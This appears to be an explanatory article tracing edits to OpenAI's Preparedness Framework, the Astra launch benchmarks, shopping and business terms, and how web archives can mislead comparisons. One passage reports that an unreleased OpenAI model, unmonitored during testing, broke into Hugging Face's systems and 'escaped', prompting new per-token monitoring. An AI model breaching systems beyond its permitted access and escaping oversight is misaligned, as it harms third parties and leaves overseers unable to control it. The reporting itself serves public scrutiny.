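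The old rules still applied shortly before the change. In a 7 February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could continue developing only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards.

Under a new clause about rivals, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had done so first. The text allows that only under those conditions.

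OpenAI reasons that its own caution prevents less harm once a similar model with weaker protection is available elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed competitive pressure, rather than safety, governing OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but this only partly answers him, because the required minimum falls whenever the least careful competitor weakens its protections.

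Under a less noticed passage, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Those conditions do not apply here, and OpenAI need not announce that this factor affected the result. OpenAI wrote in the changelog that it had "clarified" its focus on risks beyond those that other available systems already pose, although the 2023 version had no such provision. Someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the safeguards could be relaxed, but OpenAI did write in its public post that it "may adjust our requirements".

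OpenAI did report the removal of persuasion in both places, and explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the move was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon.

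As a result, outsiders now have to watch more documents. For instance, the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, so a critic who wants to know whether the rules on it have changed must compare versions of the Model Spec and the usage policies. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026.

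### Was Adler right about the fine-tuning tests?

Steven Adler's charge that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" was based on changes to its policy on testing fine-tuned models. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and left without safeguards, to see the "worst known case". In 2025 it wrote that its tests should approximate what a given attacker could get out of the model, using the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the model's weights, the numbers others need to run or retrain the model. It no longer generally requires tests of fine-tuned versions for models it keeps on its own servers.

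Adler was also right that OpenAI did not tell readers. Its post doesn't mention fine-tuning. In the changelog item on testing, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and says that it will "consider a range of techniques". That sounds like an addition, so a reader would not guess that OpenAI had dropped a test. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it never claimed that the list was complete. But it did include the retirement of the labels "low" and "medium", which matters much less than the loss of a worst-case test.

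OpenAI left other cuts out of the changelog besides the fine-tuning tests. In 2023 it promised to repeat its tests during training after every doubling of effective computing power, and to have independent third parties audit the results. Its Preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and the board. None of these commitments survives in the same form, and the closest item in the changelog "clarifies" the governance process. The board's safety committee can still ask for reports.

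Some of the unlisted changes made the framework stricter. In 2023 a model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI lowered the threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches that level, and triggers the strictest precautions, sooner. OpenAI also loosened the biological threshold in 2025 by removing a criterion that counted a model as Critical if it let anyone create a known threat. The changelog covers neither edit, so the omissions included more than the changes critics would dislike.

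Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to Adler. The framework offers a partial answer, because OpenAI wanted its tests to match the access attackers would have. Someone who can only type questions into ChatGPT can't fine-tune the model behind it, so a fine-tuned version may overstate the danger. OpenAI also treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them. OpenAI also concedes that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since techniques improve after release. Testing fine-tuned versions gave it some margin against both theft and later improvements in technique.

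Adler wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the update. According to Goldman and Kahn, others praised its clearer risk categories and its new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The 2023 version had only "one extremely frustrating sentence" on whether models would act as their developers intend, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

The blogger thezvi objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers. A comparison with the 2023 version supports him. One of that version's five main elements was a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI replaced with five criteria that a risk must meet and a list of areas for further research.

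### What has OpenAI published since August 2026?

In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had replaced most of the framework's text in 2025, though parts of the thresholds dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) incorrectly dates most of the document to 2023.

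The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that outside organisations would help with the revision. OpenAI also described a new monitoring system, which checks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model processes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

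By early December 2026 OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework. In the 2025 version it had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. But in its 1 September post *Path to Astra*, it gave its new Astra model a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first it had given, and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework in force. On 5 November it gave the same rating to a version built to find and exploit security flaws, which went to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

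The missing update leaves a gap, even though an expectation is weaker than a promise. The 2025 framework's one specific guideline for a Critical cybersecurity model is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have met this condition, since it paused some of its work on Astra in August and *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. But that standard is in a post about one model, and the framework itself still has no Critical standard.

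Other new commitments are also outside the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, says that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These rules are stricter than the 2025 text. But the post also says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the framework the group reviews a report on every covered model. The difference could be loose phrasing, but outsiders can't tell which description applies until OpenAI publishes the new framework.

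OpenAI has restored something like the outside audits of 2023. In November it signed agreements for four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. California had sued OpenAI the same week, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

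InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes OpenAI's latest publication, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing a set limit, but they left open who would enforce this. OpenAI also said that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If so, it would struggle to use its own clause about rivals, which requires it to confirm rigorously that a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

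OpenAI may also have changed the staffing behind the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The 2023 framework listed the team's duties, including the tests and the monthly report, but the section on responsibilities in the 2025 version assigns no duties to a preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore have reorganised the team without editing the framework.

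### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document supplements the old one.

The new document covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. It has no clause about rivals. It also brings back a version of the persuasion risk, under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI has not restored the graded tests it dropped in 2025, and it sets no risk levels for this category. It calls its approach "exploratory"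 and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

OpenAI also promises in this document to record material updates in a changelog, with reasons, and to publish the changelog within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework contains no such promise, although OpenAI did provide a changelog in 2025. OpenAI decides which updates are material, so the rule might not have covered the fine-tuning change, but it would have required OpenAI to give a reason for any change it listed.

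The promise does not yet seem to have been tested. On 9 September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a loading indicator appearing on the web page that links to the framework. A day later, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded its disappearance. Neither record concerns the framework's substance. ConductAtlas's page about the framework notes that it has also taken down clauses it had published from the document, so its site currently can't be used to find changes in the text.

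### Three edits to the safety page

OpenAI's general safety page has no changelog, so a tracker's records are especially useful there. The page has one sentence each on how OpenAI teaches its models, tests them and learns from their use, and links to other publications. The tracker ConductAtlas logged changes to the page on 2 June, 19 August and 5 September 2026.

In the June record, which sounds the most serious, ConductAtlas (2026) mistakenly reported that OpenAI had removed three sentences about feedback and testing, cutting the page from 14 sentences to 11. Its own side-by-side comparison shows all three in the new version, word for word. The text missing from the new version was the page's title and three copies of the message "Your browser does not support the video tag". Each message ended in a full stop, which had separated a heading from the sentence after it. Without the messages,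 the software joined each sentence to its heading and counted all three sentences as deleted.

The messages may appear on some fetches and not others, depending on how the page loads for the software. In August, ConductAtlas counted three sentences as added and the title had returned, as one would expect if the messages were back. OpenAI may not have edited the page in June.

ConductAtlas (2026) confirmed that OpenAI edited the page in August. Among the publications featured there, OpenAI replaced the April 2025 Preparedness Framework and a piece on parental controls with newer items, including one from August on the pace of model development. ConductAtlas stored the new version at 00:06 UTC on 19 August, which was still the afternoon of 18 August in San Francisco. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework.

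ConductAtlas also logged new links that day on OpenAI's pages for two system cards and the Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that OpenAI was refreshing its website's recommended reading as new posts came out, rather than hiding a document that had become awkward. OpenAI withdrew no commitment by changing the links, and it used the framework to rate Astra two weeks later. But visitors to the safety page did lose a prominent link to rules that still applied.

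On 5 September OpenAI added a "Load more" button to its list of publications. ConductAtlas (2026) says in its summary that OpenAI removed links to several system cards and technical reports, but later in the same record it says that readers can still reach them through the button. The second account is more likely, since such a button normally reveals the rest of a list, and the software probably recorded only what was visible before anyone pressed it. Pressing the button would show whether the links are still there. If they are, OpenAI has only made its safety reports slightly harder to find. However, a crawler that doesn't press buttons may store a shorter list from now on, and someone comparing captures could mistake that for a deletion.

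## What was changed on launch posts, help pages and business terms in 2026?

Two days after OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical cybersecurity rating, it launched the model and changed some of the benchmark scores in the launch post the same afternoon. By 5 September it had reversed most of those changes. In November, reporters drew attention to edits on a help page for shoppers and in the contract for a new business service. OpenAI's policies had usually stood for months or years before an edit, which gave outsiders time to save the old text, but some figures in the launch post lasted less than a day.

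### The scores in the Astra launch post

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) used Internet Archive captures to reconstruct how OpenAI published the post on 3 September 2026. OpenAI put it online shortly after the planned time of 2 p.m. Eastern, then withdrew it. The company's X account shared the link at 3:32, but readers got an error message, and at 3:50 Altman wrote that the company had "hit a little snag". About an hour later Fortune could open the page, and by then or soon afterwards five benchmarks on it had new scores.

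The captures from 2:23 to 3:11 have the original figures, and one from 5:17 or 5:20 (Forlini gives both times) has the new ones. She also recorded what the page showed when she wrote her article on 4 September. A copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* from 5 September shows further changes. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol is the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, and the Claude models belong to Anthropic.

| Figure | 3 Sept, 2:23 pm | 3 Sept, by 5:20 pm | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
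|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
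| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, concluded that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way". That is fair for the evening of 3 September. The edits had halved Astra's published hallucination rate, lowered Sol's and Fable 5.1's scores on FrontierMath, and slightly raised Astra's coding score on Terminal-Bench. The exceptions were the health benchmark, on which the Claude models gained, and ExploitBench, on which Sol's score doubled and Astra's lead shrank.

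By 5 September, OpenAI had restored the original figures for hallucination, FrontierMath and ExploitBench. The edits that lasted raised Astra's Terminal-Bench score by 0.2 points and the Claude models' HealthBench Professional scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points, so the post ended up slightly less flattering to Astra than the first version. But most people read a launch post on the day of the launch, and anyone who opened this one that evening saw the version most favorable to Astra.

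FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Tier 4 percentages in the post all match, allowing for rounding, whole numbers of problems out of 41. On that basis, Astra solved 40, and OpenAI first credited Fable 5.1 with 36, then 32, then 34, then 36 again. The ten-point drop from 36 to 32 was a difference of only four problems.

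The hallucination benchmark is OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't rerun it to check which figure is right. Both models' rates fell, by 2.2 points for Astra and 2.8 for Sol, which suggests that OpenAI changed how it ran or graded the test for both. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI writes that Astra is "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. If that sentence refers to the same benchmark, it fits the original rates of 4.2% and 12.2% but not the evening's figures, which give a ratio of almost five to one.

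### How OpenAI explained the changes

OpenAI would not tell Fortune why it had withdrawn the post. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the benchmarks. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had made "fixes" so that the scores were its "best estimate of available model performance". According to Forlini, separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team that publishes them.

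Noise between test runs doesn't explain why Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to exactly 4.2% within about a day, because a fresh run would be unlikely to match the earlier figures to the decimal for both Astra and Sol. OpenAI was more likely choosing between results it already had. Several teams were sending in numbers and the post went up twice in an afternoon, so someone may have published the wrong set through carelessness rather than manipulation, although OpenAI hasn't said this happened.

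The explanation fits the rivals' scores less well. Forlini reports that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. If that is where Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score came from, noise in OpenAI's runs could not have changed it, and someone must have replaced one source with another. HealthBench Professional is an exception. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI writes that it ran all the Claude models itself, graded their answers with GPT-5.4, and used Opus 5 to answer where Fable 5.1's provider had blocked a reply. A change in how it treated the blocked questions could easily have raised a score by a point or two.

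OpenAI has given one reason to prefer the lower of Sol's two ExploitBench scores and another to prefer the higher. Its internally built version of the test asks a model to exploit 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On 4 September OpenAI told Fortune that it might change the score from 11.5% back to 5.5%, because Sol had scored 11.5% at a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It had made the change by the next day. But in a new or revised footnote it called the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit" in the test, a limit that customers using Sol's maximum setting would not face, and added that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits.

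The 5.5% figure reflects what customers get under the first account but understates it under the second. Both accounts may be partly true if the higher-scoring run differed in more than one way. The choice of figure affects the comparison with Astra, which scored 39%, about seven times Sol's lower figure and a little over three times the higher one. OpenAI kept the lower figure in the table, which makes the contrast larger. It printed the higher figure underneath, a fuller disclosure than it gave for any of the remaining changes.

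Researchers outside OpenAI disagreed about how suspicious to be. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI's post makes this easy because it reports scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across a model's reasoning settings, so trying another setting can raise a score but never lower it. The small rise on Terminal-Bench fits their suspicion, but the hallucination figures don't, because a company chasing the best number would have kept the 2%.

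Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. He told Fortune that the model version, the computing allowance and the grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revised a score. OpenAI could have done so with a line or two under the table.

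### The figure that hardly changed

Astra's most widely repeated score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The draft that OpenAI gave reporters before publication had 98.6%. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* printed that score and the earlier 57.7% on Terminal-Bench, which OpenAI's page no longer shows. Forlini and TNW both give the published ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.99%, but a launch-day copy of the post has 99.9%, so the extra digit is probably a mistake.

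OpenAI said such adjustments are a normal part of checking results before publication, which is reasonable for a draft. Readers had more reason to object to how OpenAI presented the final figure. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it remembers between steps. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for carrying the model's reasoning forward. OpenAI's table put the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, a figure that came from the standard harness, according to TNW.

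In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, but did not disclose that the scores beside Astra's came from a different one. The table also listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, though that model cleared every level when Nvidia built a harness for it. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison.

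Astra's two scores are 37 points apart, a gap several times larger than any edit in the table above. Nobody could have found it by comparing captures, because the figure was the same in every one.

### Other versions of the same announcement

OpenAI edited the words of the launch post as well as the scores. On 3 September it wrote that customers would get Astra through its API and Amazon's cloud service. Two days later the same sentence also listed Microsoft Azure, although it still described what was rolling out "today". The addition is harmless, but it shows that text in an OpenAI post may have been written after the date at the top.

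The translations also differ from one another. In a copy of the Filipino version from 10 September, OpenAI credits Claude Fable 5 (the model before 5.1) with 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4. A Dutch copy from the same day gives 87.8%, which matches the English figure of 5 September. The Dutch page also has rows that the English one lacks, including one for the easier FrontierMath tiers, and its table compares Astra with an older Gemini model from Google. The translators probably worked from an earlier draft that nobody updated afterwards. An out-of-date translation can be as useful as an old capture for reconstructing what OpenAI deleted, though it may never have matched the English page.

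OpenAI does keep a change log for the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with entries dated 9, 22 and 29 September. On 9 September OpenAI disclosed that it had removed a chart "to reduce confusion", and on 22 September that it had revised Astra's HealthBench values to correct a "misconfiguration". The 22 September entry doesn't give the old values or the direction of the correction, so a reader needs an earlier copy of the report to learn whether Astra's results got better or worse.

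Even so, readers of the log can see that a figure has changed and roughly why. The launch post had no such log on 5 September, though the two documents report some of the same kinds of test and customers and reporters are more likely to read the launch post. Reuel and Hardy also found that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucination, the benchmark whose results had changed most visibly, and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether a two-point difference is real.

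### The shopping help page

ChatGPT can show a list of products when a user asks for help with a purchase. In the old version of the help page, OpenAI described these results as "selected independently by ChatGPT" and "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". OpenAI replaced this with "Product results are not ads; how products and merchants are selected is described below."

Juozas Kaziukėnas pointed out the change on X after seeing it on the website AI Visibility Journal. Search Engine Roundtable, which covers the search industry, then compared the live page with an archived copy and published the differences in November 2026. It called the change "substantial" and didn't report a reply from OpenAI.

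OpenAI still says that ChatGPT's product results are not ads, but it no longer claims in the same sentence that ChatGPT chooses them independently or that partnerships have no influence. PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* quotes an earlier version in which results "are selected by ChatGPT independently and are not ads", with no mention of partnerships. OpenAI seems to have added the claim about partnerships later, then removed it together with the claim of independence.

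The new wording doesn't show that partners now get better placement. OpenAI has commercial and technical links with sellers that could make the old sentence hard to defend even if nobody pays for a ranking. For example, OpenAI says it already receives product data from stores on Shopify, an e-commerce platform, through a shared catalogue that helps their products "appear more accurately and completely" in ChatGPT, which benefits those stores. A cautious lawyer could have removed "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships" for that reason alone. But shoppers used to have a plain answer about whether partners get preference, and now they have to work it out from a description of the selection process.

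OpenAI edited the neighbouring sentence too. It used to say that ChatGPT could show "links to sites where you can learn more or purchase", and now says "available ways to purchase". OpenAI was evidently updating the page to reflect that users could buy through more than a link, and it may have removed the assurance as part of that revision. In August, on a separate page about its more detailed shopping research feature, OpenAI still described results as "organic" and based on publicly available retail sites.

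OpenAI made the edit before the November reports. Its help pages show only how long ago they were last updated, such as "5 hours ago", and don't list what changed. A copy of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* dated 1 August has the old assurance, and one dated 24 August has the new wording. That would put the edit in August, but a copy filed under 3 June also has the new wording. The 1 August copy came from a different server address, which may have been delivering an outdated page, or OpenAI may have switched back and forth. Either way, the new sentence had been online for at least ten weeks or so before the trade press reported it.

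### The Business Hub terms

OpenAI rewrote the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub within hours of a reporter's questions. The Hub, launched in November 2026, shows a business with a verified account how often ChatGPT mentions its website and how many people click through. Before that, news publishers mostly had to estimate those numbers. To see the data, a business had to accept terms that OpenAI published on 10 November.

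Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes lawyers' concerns about Section 10 of the terms. The section required customers to settle disputes through a private arbitrator instead of a court and barred them from joining together in a class action. It appeared to cover some claims that had arisen before the customer signed up. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, said that publishers who accepted could face restrictions on how they pursued claims over content they had already published. If they did not opt out of arbitration within 30 days, they might have less access to evidence, fewer chances to appeal and no public ruling for others to rely on.

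The potential harm to publishers was large, because several of them accuse AI companies of using their articles without permission, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over it. A newspaper's marketing department might have signed up for traffic statistics without realising that this affected the newspaper's copyright position. One industry executive told Digiday that they had warned publishers' legal teams about the terms after 10 November.

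A publisher would have lost more by agreeing to a release, which gives up a claim, than by agreeing to arbitration, which moves the claim to a private forum. The coverage blurs this distinction. Chapell's objections concern arbitration. Gary Kibel, a partner at the law firm Davis+Gilbert, read the terms as an attempt to get a release as well, and OpenAI also used the word "release" in its statement about the revision. If Kibel was right, a publisher that opted out of arbitration might still have given up its claim.

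Digiday contacted OpenAI on 18 November, and hours later the terms had changed. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the date and said the earlier terms "were not intended to cover this scenario". The company had replaced a separate provision on "covered claims" with language in Section 5.2. The release in that section covers claims arising from a customer's Business Agent, a chatbot that answers on behalf of one business, and from the data used with it. Kibel agreed that the waiver no longer covers unrelated disputes with OpenAI. Another lawyer, speaking anonymously, said customers still give up the right to ask a court to stop OpenAI from using certain customer data, although they can sue for damages.

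Kibel did not accept that OpenAI had made a mistake. He said the original clause was "certainly not an oversight" and was "incredibly intentional", because OpenAI had put the terms out. That shows only that OpenAI chose to publish the clause. Companies reuse broad dispute clauses, and whoever added this one may not have thought about newspapers. But somebody drafted it to cover past claims, and OpenAI was already fighting publishers in court, so its lawyers had every reason to know which past claims mattered most. OpenAI's answer would be more convincing if it had said which scenario the clause was meant for.

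Digiday's questions almost certainly prompted the revision, since the terms had been public for eight days when OpenAI decided to fix them that afternoon. Fortune's questions may have had the same effect in the Astra case. OpenAI restored Sol's and Fable 5.1's original scores soon after Fortune asked about the changes, but the hallucination rates had already gone back before Fortune published. When The Intercept asked about the military ban in 2024, OpenAI explained its new wording but did not restore the old wording. A company can more easily give up a clause in a contract it needs businesses to sign, since customers who dislike the clause can refuse.

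Weeks earlier, publishers had similarly objected that Meta's new commercial terms would let it scrape its business customers' websites. After a coordinated international protest, Meta publicly paused the terms until it could explain them. OpenAI instead replaced its wording at once, which protected new customers sooner. Digiday doesn't report whether OpenAI also told the businesses that had accepted the terms between 10 and 18 November, or whether the narrower release applies to them. If the release doesn't apply, some may have missed the 30-day deadline for opting out of a clause that OpenAI says it never meant to apply.

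## What can web archives prove, and how have comparisons gone wrong?

Fortune could reconstruct the edits to the Astra launch post because the Wayback Machine had captures from before and after them. A single capture shows only that a crawler requested a certain address at a certain time and received the saved text. It doesn't show when OpenAI edited the text, who made the edit, why, or what other visitors were reading then. Comparisons go wrong when someone draws one of those conclusions from the capture alone.

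Even two good copies of a page can leave it unclear exactly when and why an edit was made. In a copy of the usage policies printed on 3 October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it held people "accountable for appropriate use of our services", the opposite of what it meant. A copy printed on 7 November has the corrected wording, "inappropriate use", but its changelog doesn't mention the correction. OpenAI made the edit at some point in those 35 days, almost certainly because somebody spotted the mistake. The reason is clear only because the original wording was an obvious error. If OpenAI had changed what the policy was meant to say, the same two copies would have left its motive unknown.

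### Gaps between captures

The crawler visits a page at intervals, so it misses any version that a publisher posts and replaces between two visits. A crawler that comes once a day, at times unrelated to the edits, has about a one-in-eight chance of catching a version that is online for three hours. The first Astra scores were online for little more than an hour, so a daily crawler would probably have missed them. The Wayback Machine also visits less popular sites less often, according to *FP-Radar* (2021), a study of browser tracking that relied on old captures.

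Some gaps come from outages at the Internet Archive itself. Cyberattacks took down its servers in early October 2024, and when the Wayback Machine returned on 14 October, people could view old captures but not add new ones. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is fully back in action* (2024) reports that Save Page Now, which lets anyone request a capture, came back on 4 November. The Internet Archive announced that pages "archived since October 9" would start to appear. Gizmodo's *The Internet Archive Returns Just in the Nick of Time* instead described them as pages that users had "attempted to save", and noted that the Internet Archive gave no date for finishing the work.

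If the software stored the pages in October, the late additions contain October's text, but if it stored only the requests, they contain whatever was online when it later fetched the pages. The time recorded for each capture should show which happened. None of the main OpenAI cases depends on those weeks, but a missing capture from then is not meaningful.

A longer gap opened in 2025. Deck and Tameez (2025) counted captures of 100 news homepages for a Nieman Lab study, *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*. The total fell from 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May to 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October, according to Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's Snapshotting Breakdown*. That is a fall of 87% over periods of almost equal length. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, blamed a breakdown in some archiving projects. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has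 been archiving way less lately* reports missing captures of government websites as well.

The Wayback Machine's captures of the homepage of the Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian newspaper, fell from an average of 85 a day to one, according to Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*. An outsider could date an edit to within about 17 minutes at the old rate, but only to within a day at the new one.

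The study didn't cover OpenAI's website, but the months with few captures include June 2025, when OpenAI took down the io announcement, and probably cover the day it posted its new usage policies, which were online by 3 October. A researcher dating either event should check the list of captures first instead of assuming the crawler saved pages as often as usual.

Many pages have no capture. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about a quarter of sampled pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible, and estimates that the Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% of those dead pages. A missing capture is therefore weak evidence that a text was never public. Even if no capture of OpenAI's economic blueprint contains the "politically unbiased" line, OpenAI may have posted it.

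### What the crawler received and what visitors saw

For some pages, the server sends a nearly empty frame and a script that then fetches the text. *FP-Radar* reports that, as of 2021, the Wayback Machine did not fully run such scripts when it saved a page, so it missed some of what they would have loaded. A paragraph missing from a capture may therefore have been visible to readers at the time. ConductAtlas made a similar error with OpenAI's safety page, mistaking a change in how the page loaded for the deletion of three sentences.

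A website can also give different visitors different text. OpenAI has separate terms for different regions, and ConductAtlas' *Usage Policy and Content Restrictions* concerns the document it lists as "Terms of Use (ROW)", for the rest of the world. A crawler in one country may receive only that country's version. Companies also test new wording on some visitors before everyone gets it, so a capture may contain either the old or the new version. Either practice could explain why saved copies of the shopping help page from the summer of 2026 contradict one another on when the new wording appeared.

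A publisher could deliberately show an archive a different page from the one visitors see. For *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) set up websites and asked eight archiving services, including the Wayback Machine, to save pages from them. They recorded each crawler's network address and the distinctive way it opened an encrypted connection. A site's operator can use that information to recognise the crawler and block it or give it a different page. Nothing in the known OpenAI cases suggests this happened, and the best protection against it is a second kind of evidence besides the archive's copy. Semafor, for example, saw the old "core values" in a capture and the new ones on the live page.

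Some sites openly block the archive's crawler. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but *FP-Radar* notes that the Wayback Machine has crawled sites regardless of it since 2017. A site can still block the crawler's requests. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, reports Wired's count of 23 news organisations that do so because they fear that AI companies will train models on the stored articles. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes the same trend in local news. These blocks don't affect captures of OpenAI's own pages, but they do affect captures of news coverage about its edits. Newspapers also revise their articles, and without captures nobody can check what a report on a silent edit first claimed.

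The Internet Archive also hides captures, both past and future, when a site's owner asks it to. A comparison that anyone could once check may therefore become impossible to check. Saving both versions in more than one place makes the evidence more likely to last.

Redirects cause errors that are harder to notice. If the Wayback Machine has no capture from the exact time in a link, it sends the reader to the nearest one. For instance, a stored copy of OpenAI's Charter has 5 November 2022 in its address but was captured on 7 November. Two days hardly matter here, but for a page captured once a year, the date in the link could be wrong by months, so the date to cite is the one on the capture itself.

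### Pages assembled from parts

A web page consists of a main file and many others, such as images, style sheets and scripts, and a crawler may save these on different days. When someone opens a capture, the archive's software combines the main file with the copies of the other files saved closest to it in time. The date at the top of the screen applies only to the main file.

Researchers at Old Dominion University measured how often this produces a page that never existed (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, 2015). They started with 4,000 web addresses, found captures for 2,756, and took one capture a month from each. This gave them more than 82,000 main files, each with about 20 other parts.

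*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) compares two dates for each part of an archived page: when the crawler saved it and when it was last modified, according to the original server. An image last modified in 2003 and saved in 2006 had not changed in between, so it belongs on a page saved in 2005. An image created after the main file was saved cannot have been on that page. In many cases the dates don't settle whether a part belongs, and the paper has separate classes for parts that could have existed in that form when the crawler saved the main file, parts that probably did not, and parts that nobody can judge.

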